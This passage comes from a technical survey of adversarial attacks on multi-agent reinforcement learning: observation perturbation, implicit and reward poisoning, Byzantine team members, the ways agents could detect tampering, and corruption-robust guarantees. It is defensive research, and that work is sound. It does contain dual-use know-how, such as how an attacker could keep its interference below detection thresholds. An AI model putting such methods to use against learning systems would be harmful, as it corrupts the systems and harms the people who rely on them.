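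These attacks need much less access than poisoning does. In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of them matched or beat an attack based on an imitation of the agents' policies, even though the imitation attack also needed records of the agents' actions. In two of six StarCraft tasks, Misalign came close to an attack with full access to the policies. Preparing Misalign could take as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations. The Hadamard attack was less reliable and did little better than random noise in three of the StarCraft tasks.

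*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, an attack that targets one agent at each step. It selects the agent whose mistake would do the most harm and the harmful action that agent should take, then alters the agent's observation to provoke that action. The attacker can't read the agent's neural network, so it works out the alteration on a proxy trained to imitate the agent. In eight environments, AdapAM generally did more damage than four other attacks.

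Chen, Wang and colleagues describe this as a strict black-box setting in which the attacker can access only observations and actions. However, in their threat model the attacker can control an agent's actions while preparing the attack, and the algorithm that chooses the victims also uses the environment's state and the team's reward. The table compares what each attack needs.

| Attack | Needed to prepare | Read during the attack | Changed |
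|---|---|---|---|
| Misalign | recorded observations | observations | observations of some or all agents |
| Hadamard | number of agents, size and range of observations | nothing | observations of some or all agents |
| AdapAM | observations, actions, states, team reward, temporary control of actions | state and observations | observations of one agent per step |

None of these results bears on the cost bounds for poisoning, because the agents' policies stay fixed.

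### Controlling one participant

An attacker may be unable to intercept messages but still control one of the agents. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one agent, the peer, and wants the other, the victim, to adopt a target policy as it learns to respond to the peer. The attacker does not tamper with the victim's actions or rewards, but both the rewards and the next states depend on what the peer does.

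One of their examples shows how limited this influence can be. The peer chooses $a$ or $b$, and the victim chooses $a$, $b$ or to do nothing. The victim gets 1 if its action matches the peer's, 0 if the two differ, and a fixed reward $r$ between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The peer normally plays $a$, so the victim learns to play $a$, but the attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer always plays the same action, the victim can match it and earn 1, so the peer has to randomise. If it plays $a$ with probability $q$, the victim earns $q$ on average by choosing $a$ and $1-q$ by choosing $b$. The larger of these is never below 0.5, so the attack can make doing nothing better by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r\ge 0.5+\epsilon$. If nothing limited the size of rewards, an attacker who could change them could raise $r$ above 1.

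The peer does worse in the game where joint cooperation gives a reward of 1, joint defection 0.1 and a mismatch 0.5. Cooperating is better for the victim whatever the peer does, so no peer policy can teach the victim to defect. The mixed attack can, because the attacker sees the victim's action before responding, whereas a peer must choose its action at the same time as the victim.

Even when implicit poisoning works, it can require a lot of manipulation by the measure used for Liu and Lai's attacks. If $r=0.6$ and the attacker wants a margin of 0.05, the peer must play each action at least 45% of the time. Over a million rounds, it departs from its normal action about 450,000 times. It can't stop after the victim has learned, because if it plays $b$ less than 40% of the time, the victim earns more by choosing $a$. Mohammadi and colleagues instead measure how far the peer's policy is from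 its normal one, and this measure doesn't grow over time if the change in policy is fixed.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in longer games, deciding whether any policy of the peer's can force the target is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P equals NP. The problem is hard because the peer influences both the rewards in each state and how often the victim visits it. If the peer can't affect the transitions and every state keeps recurring, the attacker can solve the problem efficiently. The mixed attack has no comparable problem, since positive target rewards are enough.

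Their practical method changes the peer's policy in small steps. It holds how often each state is visited fixed while it calculates each step, then works out the new frequencies. They tested it on a navigation task with nine states and on a warehouse task where the peer controls demand and the victim buys stock. It found attacks that needed smaller changes to the peer's policy than those found by simpler methods. The changes had to be larger when the victim was less precise in choosing its best policy or when the attacker had only partial control of the peer. When the victim was too imprecise or the attacker had too little control, the search found no attack.

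They also used neural networks for both agents, in games where the victim earns more the closer it gets to a goal and the attacker wants it to stop short. With enough weight on success, the method generally brought newly trained victims closer to the target than simple hand-written strategies. This is evidence that an attacker can steer deep learners towards a chosen policy even when the learners have no regret guarantee. The experiments covered only one victim at a time, trained against a peer with a fixed policy.

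### What the agents could notice

Liu and Lai's agents have no independent record for checking whether the environment received the actions they chose or issued the rewards they received. If a robot's motor sensors record how it moved, comparing that record with the commands exposes replaced actions, except those that look like ordinary faults such as a slipping wheel. To detect falsified rewards, the agents would need a second copy of the rewards the environment issued. Neither check works if the attacker also controls the record it relies on.

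The agents could detect the attack without checking every step. If they compare chosen and executed actions in a random 1% of steps, the chance that they miss all of 300 replaced actions is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In the one-step game with joint defection as the target, the regret bound allows up to 20,000 replaced actions over a million rounds. An attack can therefore replace a sublinear number of actions and still be almost certain to be caught. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, cited by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, covers this kind of partial checking for simpler learners.

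Agents without a second record could look for suspicious rewards. The mixed attack always gives a deviating agent a reward of zero. If an action's true reward were 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance of twenty zeros in a row would be about one in a million. But an agent that has been under attack since the start of training doesn't know what reward the action should give, and some actions really do give zero.

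The overall pattern of rewards is harder to explain without an attack. In a game with ten states and five actions, an agent would find that 40 of the 50 state-action combinations always give a reward of exactly zero. The remaining ten would also reveal the attacker's target. Agents that are supposed to receive identical rewards could detect the attack by comparing them, because an agent that deviates from the target gets zero while a partner that follows it gets a positive reward. The exploration phase of the black-box attack is even easier to notice because every agent receives the maximum reward at every step.

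An attacker who knows the average rewards could avoid the zeros by using the smaller penalty that Rangi and colleagues considered, with some random variation, but would have to replace more actions.

An attacker who disguises its interference as exploration can also be detected. Suppose an agent should explore in 5% of steps and an attacker raises this to 6%. An observer who knows the intended rate and can recognise exploratory actions could detect the difference with reasonable confidence after about 4,300 steps. To stay hidden for longer, the attacker would have to interfere less and less often.

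These calculations are theoretical, and Liu and Lai's simulations measured only cost and loss. The experiments that include defences concern other attacks. *BLAST* tests its attack against three defences for backdoored agents, while Chen, Wang and colleagues ran existing detectors on disturbed observations and found AdapAM harder to detect than competing attacks. An undated project page, *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes reward poisoning of cooperative agents, including a taxi dispatcher. It reports that the damage looks like training noise below a certain budget, and that performance visibly collapses above it. That claim hasn't been peer reviewed.

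In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey detection as well as adversarial training, which exposes agents to attacks while they learn. They note that adversarial training usually takes a lot of computing power.

### Guarantees that weaken with corruption

In environments that fail the test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, cheap reward poisoning fails even against a standard learner. Elsewhere, the learner itself has to tolerate false data. A typical guarantee limits its regret in the true environment to

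$$R_0(T)+f(C),$$

where $R_0(T)$ is the regret without an attack, $C$ is the total corruption, and $f$ describes how quickly the guarantee weakens.

Such a guarantee puts a minimum on the attack cost. Suppose the target policy earns $g$ less per step than the best policy. An agent that follows the target at nearly every step has regret of about $gT$, so a successful attack needs $f(C)$ to be at least about $gT-R_0(T)$. In the single-agent example where the best action pays 0.9 and the target pays 0.5, $g$ is 0.4. With $R_0(T)=\sqrt T$ and a million steps, the minimum depends heavily on $f$:

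| Extra regret from corruption | Least corruption for a successful attack |
|---|---|
| $C^2$ | about 630 |
| $C$ | about 399,000 |

BARBAR-RL, the learner in Rangi and colleagues' lower bound, has a guarantee of the first kind, which does not rule out an attack with a cost of order $\sqrt T$. A guarantee of the second kind would force the cost of any successful attack to grow linearly in $T$, so no successful attack could be efficient. This assumes that the guarantee counts corruption in the same way as the attack cost, but a guarantee might also count changes that the attacker would have made to actions the agent never took.

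With several agents, a regret guarantee protects them only from targets where at least one of them could gain by deviating in the true game. For example, if two agents each earn 1 whenever both play A or both play B, an attacker may want to move them from A to B. Once both play B, neither has any regret, so the guarantee does not move them back to A.

### Corrupted records of zero-sum games

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove guarantees for learning from recorded play. Their attacker can inspect the whole dataset and replace any fraction $\epsilon$ of its records, including the states and actions. The learner seeks an approximate Nash equilibrium, and its error is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

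The learner works backwards from the last step and uses cautious value estimates where it has little data. With ordinary regression, a few extreme records could distort these estimates, so Nika and colleagues use robust regression, which limits the influence of such records. The results assume that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. In an ordinary finite game, $d$ can be the number of states times the number of joint actions.

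No learner can guarantee an error below order $Hd\epsilon$, where $H$ is the episode length. The guarantees for the proposed methods depend on how well the data cover the game. In the table, "partial coverage" means that the data cover an equilibrium and the joint actions that arise when one player departs from it.

| Coverage | Attacker may change | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| All features, even after the attack | whole records | $H^2d\epsilon$ |
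| Partial, even after the attack | rewards and next states | $H^2d\epsilon$ |
| Partial, before the attack only | whole records | $H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\epsilon$ |

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the ordinary sampling error. Under a further assumption about the features, the last expression becomes $H^2d^3\epsilon$. If the learner doesn't know $\epsilon$ and the data don't cover all features, no method can guarantee that the learner approaches an equilibrium.

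The first guarantee implies that the attacker must edit a minimum share of the records. In a game with ten steps, ten states and two actions per player, $d=40$. If the players could gain a total of 1 by deviating from the attacker's target, the attacker must change at least about 0.025% of the records, ignoring constants. The minimum number of edits therefore grows in proportion to the size of the file.

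Even so, these guarantees only protect against very small attacks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in this game can't exceed 10, so a guarantee is no use once its error bound reaches 10. The first guarantee's bound reaches 10 when the attacker changes 0.25% of the records, and the bound in the last row reaches it at about one record in six million. An attacker can do a lot of damage with a small share of the records because it can concentrate its changes. If the records are spread evenly over the 400 combinations of step, state and joint action, 0.25% of them is all the data the learner has on one combination.

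*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that learn from people's preferences instead of numerical rewards.

### Hidden attackers in a cooperative team

Assuming a limit on total corruption doesn't help if the attacker can interfere at every step. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team with some compromised, or "Byzantine", members, which keep working but may behave arbitrarily. A central learner plans a joint action, and the compromised agents see the plan and may replace their own parts. The learner observes the true rewards and states but doesn't know which agents are compromised or which actions the environment received.

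The learner aims to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward, and that reward is called the security value. Suppose agent 2 is compromised in the game where joint cooperation gives a reward of 1, joint defection 0.1 and a mismatch 0.5. The attacker can push the reward down to 0.5 if the learner tells agent 1 to cooperate, and to 0.1 if it tells agent 1 to defect. The security value is therefore 0.5.

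An attacker who sees the team's plan can do more damage. Suppose the team earns 1 if its two actions match and 0 otherwise, and agent 2 is compromised. An attacker who sees the plan can always cause a mismatch, but if agent 1 chooses its action by tossing a coin, an attacker who doesn't see the plan can cause one at most half the time. Sun and Wang prove that a deterministic policy is good enough against an attacker who sees the plan, but that the team may need to randomise against one who doesn't.

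They measure the learner by its security regret, the total shortfall between the security value and the worst-case reward of the policies it uses. This splits into two parts:

$$\text{security regret}=\text{return regret}+D_K.$$

Return regret compares the security value with the policies' average return against the attacker's actual behaviour. The response gap, $D_K$, is the difference between that average return and the return the same policies would have received against the worst possible attack.

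The learner can't control $D_K$, because an attacker may hide what it can do. For example, suppose agent 1 has two actions, and the team gets a reward of 1 as long as agent 2 behaves well. If agent 2 misbehaves, one of agent 1's actions still gives 1 and the other gives 0. While agent 2 behaves well, the learner always sees a reward of 1 and can't tell which action is safe. Whatever it does, there is a version of the game in which it picks the unsafe action at least half the time on average. Sun and Wang prove that for every learner, some game gives expected security regret of at least $K/2$ after $K$ episodes, even if the learner knows which agent is compromised.

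Their own learner has expected security regret of at most order

$$H^2S\sqrt{AK}+\mathbb E[D_K],$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. Against an attacker who always does its worst, $D_K$ is zero and the regret is sublinear. The method doesn't try to identify the compromised agents. It predicts rewards and next states, and adapts a decision procedure by Appel and Kosoy (2025), improving the dependence on the number of states by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

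This guarantee doesn't cover the mixed attack, which falsifies rewards. It is also trivial when the attacker can replace every agent's action, as Liu and Lai's attacker can. Such an attacker can produce the same outcomes whatever policy the team chooses, so all policies have the same worst case.

The learner is also not ready for practical use. It needs one central planner and a procedure that solves a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly in each episode. Sun and Wang assume this procedure is available but do not show that it can run efficiently. The constants in the regret bound are also large. For a game the size of Liu and Lai's three-robot simulation, with eight states, eight joint actions and six steps, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 37 billion episodes.
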